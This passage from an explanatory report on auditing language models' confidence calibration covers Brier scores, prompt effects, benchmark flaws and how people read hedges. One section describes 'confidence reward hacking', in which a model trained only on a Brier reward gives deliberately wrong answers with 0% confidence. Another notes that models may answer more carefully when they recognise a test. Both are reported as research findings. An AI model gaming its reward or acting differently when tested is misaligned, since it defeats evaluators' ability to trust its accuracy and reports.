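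The band around the diagonal tests whether the model is calibrated, but not how large the error is. To estimate that, Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw confidence bands around the observed curve. Here, a 99% confidence interval around the observed 78% runs from about 70.5% to 85.5%, so the model's stated 90% is probably between 4 and 20 points too high.

The model's Brier score is 0.1846. Stating 75% for every answer would score 0.1875, so the model's skill is only about 2%. Its percentages separate better answers from worse ones (resolution 0.0171), but overconfidence cancels most of the benefit (miscalibration 0.0142). Replacing each percentage with the share of answers given that percentage that were right would raise the skill to 9%, or slightly less on new questions.

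To compare many models, Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each one as a point, with discrimination on the vertical axis and miscalibration on the horizontal axis. A constant forecast of the base rate sits at the origin. Models above the diagonal, where discrimination exceeds miscalibration, perform better than the constant forecast. This model would be just above the diagonal.

The error could mislead a user who relies only on answers with at least an 85% chance of being right. That user would accept the 300 answers for which the model stated 90% or 95%, but only 82% of those are right.

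The results should also include the 50 refusals. If the model would have got 10 of those questions right, its accuracy on all 450 would be 69%, compared with 75% on the 400 it answered. Declining may be sensible, but an auditor who drops refusals without saying so will overstate the accuracy of a model that avoids hard questions. The auditor can report the refusal rate next to the diagram or ask the model for a best guess anyway.

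### Two hundred answers to twenty questions

Suppose the 200 answers to which the model assigned 90% came from only 20 questions, each asked in ten wordings. A model that answers one wording correctly will usually answer the others correctly too. If the ten answers to each question were always all right or all wrong, the auditor would have only 20 separate tests. The 99% band would then run from 70% to 100%, so a result close to 78% would be unremarkable.

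Real models fall somewhere in between. If each question has m wordings and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the variance of the share right grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the band is √5.5 ≈ 2.3 times as wide. The band then starts at about 77%, so 78% is just inside it. The 200 answers carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

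The best remedy is to ask 200 different questions. If the auditor already has the reworded ones, resampling whole questions, with each question's rewordings kept together, gives a realistic uncertainty band, just as resampling whole days does for neighboring cities. Rewordings are still useful for checking whether a model gives the same percentage however a question is worded.

### The model affects the event

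Two forecasters in the same town face the same base rate of rain, which neither can change, but each model's base rate is its own accuracy.

Suppose model A gets 90% of questions right and states 90% every time. Model B gets 50% right, states 80% for half its answers and 20% for the rest, and is perfectly calibrated. A has the better Brier score (0.09 against 0.16) because it answers more questions correctly, but its percentages don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Compared with always stating the model's overall accuracy, A's skill is zero and B's is 36%. An auditor should therefore report skill as well as the Brier score.

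An audit's result depends just as much on the choice of questions. A model that always states 90% is overconfident on questions it gets right 60% of the time and underconfident on questions it gets right 98% of the time. So an auditor could get almost any verdict by choosing harder or easier questions. The auditor can reduce this problem by drawing questions from what users really ask and reporting results for hard and easy ones separately, but the verdict still applies only to questions of that kind.

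*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gave every model the same proposed answers to judge, so all the models had the same base rate of correct answers. But models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own, so an auditor who presents the answers as the user's will probably find less overconfidence than users encounter.

A model can also make its forecast come true by choosing a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. Suppose developers reward it only for a good Brier score. If it states 60% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it states 0% for an answer that is certain to be wrong, its penalty is zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and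 show that it can arise on practical datasets.

Whether this pays depends on how much the developers also reward correctness. If a right answer earns 1 point and the Brier penalty has weight k, an honest model with probability p of being right expects

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With k = 1 this equals p², which is never negative and rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With k = 2, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12, and it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0. Tan and colleagues show that this kind of reward is safe only if k is at most 1. An audit doesn't create this incentive if nobody trains on it, but it should still report accuracy next to calibration, in case a model has given up accuracy to improve calibration.

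### Prompts

A weather service publishes one number for everyone. A model's number depends on how someone asks for it. Tian and colleagues put the same science questions to ChatGPT in several ways in 2023:

| Request | ECE |
| --- | --- |
| One guess with its probability | 0.234 |
| Two guesses, each with a probability | 0.132 |
| Four guesses, each with a probability | 0.065 |
| One guess, then its probability in a second exchange | 0.340 |
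| Reasoning and one guess, then its probability in a second exchange | 0.323 |

(With several guesses, the one with the highest probability counted as the answer.)

The same model could look decently calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on how many guesses it was asked for. Asking for more guesses mostly lowered the percentages to a more suitable level. A separate measure of how well the percentages ranked the answers hardly changed, from 0.744 with one guess to 0.763 with four.

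An auditor should choose the prompt in advance, since someone who tries five and reports one can pick the result they want. If the audit is meant to protect users, the prompt should resemble what users type. It is better still to report the range of results across several reasonable prompts.

### Crowded percentages

Models often state only a few high percentages, such as 90% and 95%. This makes calibration easier to check, as it does for rounded rain forecasts. But a bin from 90% to 100% would merge those two values, so the auditor should group answers by the exact percentage stated.

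Percentages also reveal less when they crowd around a few values, and expected calibration error (ECE) can hide this. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small personal project, GPT-4o had the best ECE because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy. But more variety isn't necessarily better, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct values than Claude Sonnet 5 and was worse calibrated. The auditor should report resolution and the number of distinct values, but treat neither as a measure of calibration.

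### Leaked questions, grading errors and recognized tests

Old test questions may be in the model's training data. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer but gets only 80% of new questions right. If half the test questions have leaked and it gets all of those right, its overall accuracy will be 90% and it will look perfectly calibrated. Newly written questions avoid this problem, but once they are published, they can end up in training data too.

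A rain forecast can be checked against whether it rained, but a model's free-form answers need a judge. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to decide whether an answer matched the reference, because exact matching would have rejected many correct answers that were worded differently. Suppose a model is right on exactly 95% of the answers it gives 95% confidence, and the judge gets a random one in 20 verdicts wrong. The judge will accept about 90.5% of those answers. With 1,000 answers, the 99% band around 95% runs from 93.2% to 96.8%, so the audit will wrongly show the model to be overconfident.

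People can regrade a random sample to estimate the AI judge's error rate, and the auditor can correct for it. Removing hedges before grading also helps, because some AI judges mark hedged answers down. Very high confidence will remain hard to check. If a model is right on 99% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, a judge that is wrong 1% of the time nearly doubles the apparent number of mistakes.

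Finally, a model may answer more carefully when it recognizes a test, and audit prompts can make tests easy to recognize. For example, the forecasting platform Metaculus uses a prompt telling the model that it is "a professional forecaster interviewing for a job." An auditor can hide test questions among ordinary-looking requests and compare the results, but the questions may still stand out because requests for percentages are unusual in ordinary chat. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence about everyday use than a bad one.

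### Questions about the future

A model's closest equivalent to a rain forecast is a forecast of a future event, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by March. All the models forecast the same events, so they share a base rate, and a model normally can't affect the outcome. The answer can't be in the training data if training ended before the event. A published rule settles most questions, but some turn out to be unusable. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament.

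The main difficulty is that there are too few questions. Of the 297 that remained, roughly 170 were yes/no questions. A model that spread its forecasts evenly over ten values would use each about 17 times, and the 99% band around 20% would extend about 25 points to each side. The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts would have passed that test, because their observed rate of 5.5% is well within the band. Adding more models doesn't help, because they all forecast the same events.

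Forecast questions can also depend on each other. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason. ForecastBench, a continually updated benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, generates many of its questions from templates and data such as share prices and economic statistics. These questions resemble rain forecasts more closely because the same kind of question recurs many times, but one bad day on the stock market could decide the answers to many of them at once.

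Good calibration on such questions might not carry over to a chatbot's other answers. A model could forecast elections well and still be much too sure about the date of a battle.

### Results from live tests

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The top system came from Cassi AI. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024.

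Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and the models see the current market price. *The Copier Line*, a forum post (Dominus, 2026), reports that by August 442 forecasters had scored worse than this price and none had beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. A model that copies a well-calibrated market will look well calibrated in an audit, whatever its own judgment is like.

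Metaculus runs a separate series called FutureEval, in which a team of the ten best bots competes with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. For a yes/no question, the score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}$$

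A gap of 0.26 points is like giving the actual outcome 60% instead of 60.2%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which is like giving the actual outcome 50% instead of 61%.

This score is the difference between two logarithmic scores, so it penalizes miscalibration but doesn't measure it separately. Suppose both teams have the same information and the professionals are calibrated. The bots would then lose by about 23 points per question if they gave 95% whenever the correct probability was 75%, and by 3.4 if they gave 85%. In the spring tournament, the bots trailed by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from 4.9 points behind to 2.4 ahead. Extreme overconfidence is therefore unlikely, but the bots could still be 10 percentage points too confident.

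The percentages also may not be the model's own. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and limit how close it can get to 0% or 100%. A good score then shows that the whole system works, including any correction its makers added for overconfidence. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these specialized systems.

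### A benchmark that mixed up two probabilities

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested calibration directly with KalshiBench, a benchmark of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training data ended. The paper probably greatly overstates the calibration errors of most of the models, which it reports as very large.

The prompt asked for a yes or no answer and the probability that the answer was "yes." GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% on only one of 300 questions. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes," it should have answered "yes" nearly every time and been right about 40% of the time, because 40% of the questions resolved "yes." But 65.3% of its answers were right. It probably often answered "no" and then gave its confidence in "no," which the scoring treated as confidence in "yes."

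Comparing each model's average confidence in its own answer with its accuracy gives a fairer picture:

| Model | Published ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high reasoning) | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
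| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

(The average confidences appear to count a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no.")

All five models still look overconfident. But with 300 questions, a difference of up to about 7 points could be chance, so this measure gives only weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 is overconfident. The true margin is somewhat wider, because the questions all came from a 46-day period and some probably depended on the same news.

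Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction most of the time, so its reliability data are the most useful. Events it gave about a 5% chance happened 19% of the time, and events it gave about a 95% chance happened 70% of the time, which is the classic pattern of overconfidence. But these groups contained only 36 and 20 forecasts, and a few mixed-up answers could have exaggerated the error.

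Nel also concludes, mainly from GPT-5.2's result, that extra reasoning made calibration worse. But Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort in its spring tournament, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.2 with high effort came third among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself. Those bots had access to news and averaged five forecasts, so the two tests differ. Still, a model that gave 96% to events that happened only a third of the time would have lost too many points to come third.

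### What developers and evaluators publish

| Source | What it reports | Does it show whether stated confidence was too high? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026 | Rankings and comparisons with superforecasters | No |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | Scores with margins of error, and histograms of score differences | No |
| Nel | ECE, Brier scores, skill, and counts and observed rates for each bin | Yes, after allowing for the mix-up |
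| *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* | ECE, Brier scores and reliability diagrams for six open models | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 report, 2023 | Calibration before and after RLHF | Only for token probabilities |

Neither the ForecastBench announcement nor the spring FutureEval report includes a reliability diagram, though Metaculus did publish a calibration curve for its professionals with an earlier tournament. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that ForecastBench's main measure since March 2026 has been the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a scale from 0 to 100%. It also notes that the questions settled so far are mostly short-range. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but it is right that the choice of questions matters. The weather forecasts showed that calibration can be quite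 different at longer range.

Evaluators can help readers most by publishing a table of how often a model stated each percentage and how often the event happened. Readers can then compute any score and catch mistakes. The mix-up in KalshiBench is visible only because Nel published the counts.

### Blaming preference training

To tell whether preference training made a model more overconfident, an auditor needs the versions from just before and just after that stage, and should ask both the same questions with the same prompt. An audit of the finished model alone can't show the cause. Suppose average confidence rises from 80% to 88% and accuracy from 72% to 75%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 8 points to 13, so preference training added 5 points. Someone who saw only the final version might blame preference training for all 13.

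Even those 5 points might come from the training method rather than from what raters like. To separate the two, researchers would need to train copies of the model on different ratings, as in the three-copy experiment. For example, they could use ratings from people who mark down hedged answers for one copy and ratings from people who don't for another.

Outsiders can make the before-and-after comparison if a developer releases the model from each stage. If they have just the base model and the finished one, they can measure only the effect of post-training as a whole. With a closed model, they usually can't do either.

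## Can words such as "probably" be audited?

An auditor can check words such as "probably" after deciding what probability they stand for. That probability can come from a published scale, from how listeners interpret the words, or from how often answers with that wording are right. A model can pass by one of these standards and fail by another. Chatbots publish no scale, so listeners' interpretation usually matters most. Experiments suggest that listeners interpret a sentence without a hedge as confident.

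### Official weather terms

Brooks and colleagues couldn't check Oklahoma City rain forecasts worded as "hopefully, rain" or "maybe, even rain," because they had no way to turn such phrases into numbers. A forecaster who says "maybe, even rain" can claim to have been right whether or not it rains.

The US government's forecasters avoid this problem with an official table. The National Weather Service's *Zone Forecast Product Specifications Document* (2020) sets these terms for written local forecasts:

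| Chance of measurable precipitation | Term | Alternative for showers and thunderstorms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Slight chance, or no term | Isolated, or no term |
| 20% | Slight chance | Isolated |
| 30%, 40% or 50% | Chance | Scattered |
| 60% or 70% | Likely | Numerous |
| 80%, 90% or 100% | No term | No term |

Software writes these forecasts by choosing terms to match numbers in a database, so an auditor can check the words even where the number is missing. Suppose 400 forecasts say that rain is "likely" and it rains after 208 of them, or 52%. Even if every "likely" meant only 60%, the 99% band for the observed rate would start at about 53.7%, so the forecasts overstated the chance of rain.

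"Chance" is harder to check because it covers everything from 30% to 50%. If it rains after 32% of the "chance" forecasts, the forecaster may have been calibrated, or he may have believed 50% every time. A scale with wide steps can therefore hide an error of almost 20 points. The Weather Channel's wet bias would still have been visible, because it rained after only 5.5% of the biased forecasts, and "slight chance" means at least 10%.

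The last row of the table is important for chatbots because it gives forecasts without a qualifier an official meaning too. A forecast that just says "rain" means a chance of at least 80%.

Local pages differ slightly on the lowest chances. The National Weather Service (NWS) office in Birmingham lists "isolated" or no term at 10%, while an NWS page on fire-weather forecasts uses "slight chance" for 10% to 20%. A more serious problem is that a term's published meaning can be far from its ordinary one. The NWS's *Graphical Hazardous Weather Outlook* calculates "likelihood" by multiplying the forecaster's confidence that a hazard will occur by the share of the area it would affect. At 60% confidence and 60% coverage, this gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, which the outlook labels a "very high likelihood." A forecaster who follows this scale exactly could still mislead nearly everyone who hasn't read it.

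Forecasters also use many words that aren't in the table. *How Likely is That Chance of Thunderstorms?* examined 8,900 tweets from the agency's local offices and found mostly vague probability words and few numbers. Cross, Lenhardt and Ripberger's poster on the same research, *Words of Estimative Probability*, reports that only 0.08% of the tweets (about seven) combined words with numbers. The most common word was "possible."

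In two public surveys, people disagreed widely about what words like "probably" meant. They agreed somewhat more about phrases that gave the size of a risk, such as "low risk." They also agreed more about words for small chances than about words such as "significant" or "good," which is a problem for auditing chatbots because their stated confidence tends to be high.

### Three standards for one phrase

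The three ways of fixing a meaning test different things.

| Source of the meaning | What the auditor compares | What a mismatch shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published scale | Observed accuracy and the promised range | The speaker doesn't keep to the scale |
| Listeners | Observed accuracy and the probability that listeners assign | Listeners get the wrong impression |
| Past accuracy | Accuracy on earlier questions and on new ones | The speaker uses the phrase inconsistently |

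The last standard is easy to misuse. If an auditor defines "I think" by the share of a speaker's "I think" answers that were right, the speaker will always be calibrated on those answers. The auditor has to test the definition on new questions of the same kind.

Suppose a model begins 100 answers with "I think" and 85 of them are right. A second batch gives the same result, so the model uses the phrase consistently. But if a survey shows that listeners take "I think" to mean a 60% chance of being right, they underestimate the model's accuracy on these answers by 25 percentage points.

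The misunderstanding can waste time. If checking an answer takes 2 minutes and relying on a wrong one wastes 10, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 20%. If 15 of 100 answers are wrong, relying on all of them wastes 150 minutes. Listeners who infer a 40% chance of error will check all 100 instead, which takes 200 minutes.

The developer could fix this by training the model to say "I'm fairly sure" instead, or by telling users what "I think" means. Telling users is easier, but it depends on them reading and remembering the explanation.

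### A number or a range

So far, "I think" has meant a single number, 60%. But one listener may take it to mean 50% and another 75%, and each may have only a rough range in mind. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) therefore represents each phrase as a distribution, a curve showing how much weight each probability gets.

For example, they suggest that "maybe" could follow the curve 6s(1 − s), where s runs from 0 to 1. The curve peaks at 50% and falls to zero at both ends. On a reliability diagram with five equal bins, 100 "maybe" answers would no longer all go in the middle bin. Each answer would be divided among the bins in these proportions:

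| Bin | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of each "maybe" | 10.4% | 24.8% | 29.6% | 24.8% | 10.4% |

Representing a word by a curve instead of a single probability can change whether a model counts as calibrated. Suppose a model says "maybe" every time and is right half the time. If "maybe" means exactly 50%, the model is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If the curve spreads "maybe" over a range of probabilities, the model's accuracy is still 50% in every bin, including those near 0% and 100%, and with narrow bins the ECE is about 0.19.

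That penalty is fair if the curve shows how listeners differ from one another, because the average listener is then off by 19 points, which the single number doesn't show. The penalty seems too harsh if the curve shows the vagueness in each listener's mind, since someone who hears "maybe" as "somewhere around half" hasn't been misled.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital. They treated the phrase in the X-ray report as the forecast and the more detailed CT scan as the outcome, and took the meaning of each phrase from a survey of radiologists. Conditions that radiologists described with words such as "possibly" were present more often than the words implied, and those they called "likely" were present less often. The outcome data were imperfect, because CT reports also contain hedges and a language model extracted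 the findings from both sets of reports.

This approach also suggests corrections that people can follow. One recommended change was to write "may" instead of "likely" when reporting edema (excess fluid), which a radiologist can apply more easily than an instruction to lower his probabilities by 12%.

The same team asked language models to express confidence either as a percentage or by choosing from 12 phrases. These are the ECEs, with each phrase converted to its average probability:

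| Model | Science exams: percentage | Science exams: phrase | Common misconceptions: percentage | Common misconceptions: phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The phrases were better calibrated in all six comparisons. But GPT-4o had written both the phrases and their meanings, so the test measured how well the models used the phrases as GPT-4o defined them. Calibration was worse when the meanings came from a survey of people, who are the ones chatbots talk to.

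Newer research has the same weakness. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list hedging expressions and three smaller language models to rate how confident sentences containing them sounded. This method is much cheaper than a survey and could be a reasonable approximation, but an auditor should compare at least some of the models' ratings with people's before relying on them.

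### People rely on plain statements

Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to confidence words by having them play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. The questions asked for the capitals of countries that few people know, so players would have to go by Marvin's wording. In the first experiment, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's." They chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

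People relied on Marvin about 90% of the time after a strengthener such as "I'm certain," and about as often after a plain opening such as "The answer is." They relied on him only about 10% of the time after a hedge.

These figures measure whether people rely on an answer, not how likely they think it is to be right. Someone who relies on an answer might think it is 99% likely to be right or only 60%, so an auditor can't plot the 90% on a reliability diagram as if it were a stated probability.

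The next experiments tested the effect of misleading wording. Three new groups of 25 people each played 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on Marvin earned a point if he was right and lost a point if he was wrong, while looking up the answer scored zero. In one group, strengtheners always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. The other two groups had five misleading replies in the first 20 rounds, then 30 rounds with reliable wording.

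| Marvin's wording | Average performance, first 20 rounds | Average performance, last 30 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The group with reliable wording throughout averaged 97%. By the later rounds, these players relied on 99% of the strengthened answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. People can therefore learn what a speaker's words mean if they get quick feedback, which chatbot users often lack.

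Players recovered fully from early underconfidence but not from early overconfidence. The scoring doesn't explain the difference, because a bad choice scored one point less than a good one in both cases. Players who had seen confident errors also relied on hedged answers more often, 9% of the time compared with 3% in the control setting, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. Perhaps they had concluded that Marvin's wording meant little, whether confident or hedged.

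The groups were small. Zhou and colleagues also left out the 20% of participants with the lowest scores to remove people who weren't trying, which may have made players look better at learning than they are. It is unclear how long the effect of early errors would last beyond 30 rounds.

The finding about plain statements still means that an auditor must count unmarked answers as confident claims. Suppose the model that said "I think" 100 times also gave 900 plain answers, and that it got 88% of those right while listeners took them to be 97% certain.

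| Wording | Answers | Share right | Listeners' reading | Error in listeners' reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I think" | 100 | 85% | 60% | 25 points too low |
| Plain | 900 | 88% | 97% | 9 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 87.7% | 93.3% | 5.6 points too high |

An auditor who searched only for confidence words would report that the model sounds much too unsure. Including the plain answers reverses the verdict.

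The table also shows that "I think" is a poor warning. Listeners take it to mean a drop of 37 points in accuracy, but the hedged answers are only 3 points less accurate than the plain ones. Hedges and strengtheners were more informative in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023. On four-option multiple-choice questions, those models were right 53% of the time when they used strengtheners and 32% when they used hedges. Even so, nearly half of their answers with strengtheners were wrong.

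### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants never saw the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

The table compares people with models by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

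| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's confidence in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it. People also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the size of this error may differ in everyday use.

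In a second experiment, they had the models begin with "I am sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure," and varied the length of the explanation. Participants were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For an auditor, this means that two answers that both begin "I am somewhat sure" can differ in how sure they sound if one has a paragraph of reasons after it.

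Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Honest expressions of uncertainty are much more useful to people who can look up the answer.

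### Hedging faithfully

A hedge can match a model's internal confidence and still mislead readers about the model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues call agreement between expressed and internal confidence "faithful calibration," and agreement between confidence and accuracy "factual calibration." They estimate internal confidence from how consistently the model answers the same question.

Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten. The answer "certainly Sydney" would be faithful but wrong. "Perhaps Sydney" would usefully warn the listener, but the hedge wouldn't reflect any inconsistency in the model's answers. This resembles Murphy's distinction between a forecast's consistency and its quality.

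Liu and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash at 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, even with a prompt designed to improve the models' hedging. These scores don't measure how often answers hedged with "probably" are right. They help explain a bad audit result, since a misleading hedge could come from a model's overconfidence or from poor wording of its doubts.

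Even faithful and well-calibrated confidence may not cleanly separate wrong answers from right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. To reduce that rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its right answers. If it hedged the doubtful answers instead, most of its right answers would carry a warning.

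### Long answers

Most of these experiments used questions with one short answer. A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, some hedged and some not. An auditor can split such a text into claims, decide how much confidence the wording gives each one, and check whether each claim is true, but every step can introduce errors.

The sentence "The bridge probably opened in 1932 and was designed by a Danish engineer" makes at least two claims, but it isn't clear whether "probably" applies to the one about the engineer. Software that splits the sentence into separate claims might attach "probably" to both, or drop it because it isn't part of the fact being checked.

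Such mistakes can make hedges look less informative than they are. Suppose a set of answers contains 800 plain claims, of which 90% are right, and 200 hedged claims, of which 60% are right. If the software wrongly extends the hedges to 100 plain claims, 90 of which are right, the group labeled hedged grows to 300 claims, of which 210, or 70%, are right. The measured gap in accuracy between plain and hedged claims then shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20. The auditor can estimate this error by having people split a sample of the answers by hand.

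Claims in the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it may get the birthplace, career and date of death all wrong. With 50 answers of 20 claims each and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer, the 1,000 claims carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. The auditor should therefore resample whole answers.

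The result of an audit also depends on whether it scores each claim or the whole answer. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. "I'm fairly confident" at the top of that answer might be reasonable for a typical claim but far too strong for the answer as a whole.

Liu and colleagues score each sentence, which they consider a better compromise between cost, ease of interpretation and natural language than scoring claims or whole responses. A sentence can contain both right and wrong claims, so the auditor needs a rule for grading such sentences before starting.

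Simple counts also treat all claims as equally important. If an answer about a drug gives 19 correct facts about its history and the wrong dose, 95% of its claims are right. An auditor could weight claims by importance, but would have to set the weights in advance to avoid tuning the result.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, propose a signal that would be easier to audit. They trained a model to insert a special marker while reasoning whenever its current step seemed unreliable. The marker has no everyday meaning that people could misread, and its position shows where the doubt arose, unlike a single score at the end. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% before training to 59% after. That still leaves about two-fifths of wrong answers unmarked, and an auditor would also need to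 know how often the marker appeared with right answers.

### Other languages

The evidence about listeners comes from a narrow group. Zhou and colleagues studied English phrases and recruited only people in the United States, and Steyvers and colleagues recruited native English speakers living there. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the use of hedges and strengtheners varies greatly between languages and cultures. Even among their own participants, some people relied on phrases that fell between the two categories and others did not.

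A dictionary translation of "probably" may therefore sound more or less certain than the English word. A plain statement might also sound less confident in a language whose speakers hedge less often, though neither experiment tested this. A model could be equally accurate in two languages, use matching words in both, and still mislead listeners in only one. An auditor can reuse the questions and grading rules in a new language, but needs a new survey of how listeners interpret the model's wording.

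## Does the model know better than it says, and can training make it say so?

The answer to both questions is partly yes. Language models contain information about which of their answers are likely to be right, but their stated confidence reflects it poorly. Training with a suitable reward has cut one small model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 on familiar kinds of questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other subjects the error stayed around 0.2. It is still unclear whether users would like the retrained models, or whether the improvement would last through a later round of preference training.

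### An internal signal of accuracy

A forecaster who believes 5% but announces 20% has a better estimate than the one announced. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar unstated estimate inside three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. Each model answered each question 50 times to measure its actual success rate.

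They then fitted a "linear probe," the weighted sum of the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) that best predicts this success rate. They took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the prompt didn't mention confidence. In the base version of Qwen, the probe's output correlated with the success rate at 0.80. On held-out questions, such probes explained up to 55% of the variation in success rate. A second kind of probe predicted the percentage that the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem, and explained up to 85% of the variation in it.

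Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of Qwen's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so the two probes are nearly as unrelated as random directions.

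A single direction for each signal can be misleading, because many different weightings can predict the same thing. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each signal and removed one set at a time. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power without the accuracy directions, while the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% without the confidence directions, so the signals overlap somewhat in some layers.

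The confidence direction also controls how much confidence the model states. As the researchers went from subtracting the direction to adding it, Llama's average stated confidence on mathematics rose from 18% to 86%. They then used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steered the stated confidence toward that target. ECE on mathematics fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

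This is good evidence that the information is in the model, but weaker evidence that the model could report it unaided. The probe was trained on graded answers, and the steering makes the model output the probe's estimate. A developer could get much the same benefit by printing that estimate next to the answer.

By a different measure in the same study, the two directions were weakly aligned when the model was prompted only for a rating (cosine up to 0.26), but opposed when it was prompted for a rating and a solution (cosine as low as −0.63). Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination," but their combined prompt puts the rating first, so the model gives the number before it has reasoned about the problem. Something else about the combined request probably causes the reversal.

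The models were small, all the questions had checkable answers, and the detailed geometry comes mainly from one base model. The probe may also be detecting that a question looks hard, which is useful but isn't quite self-knowledge. A linear probe that Damani and colleagues trained on the last layer of their own Qwen model did much worse, with an AUC of only 0.55 on familiar questions and 0.53 on other subjects. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, since Guo and colleagues found the strongest signal of coming errors in the middle layers.

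### Why a readable signal doesn't show intent

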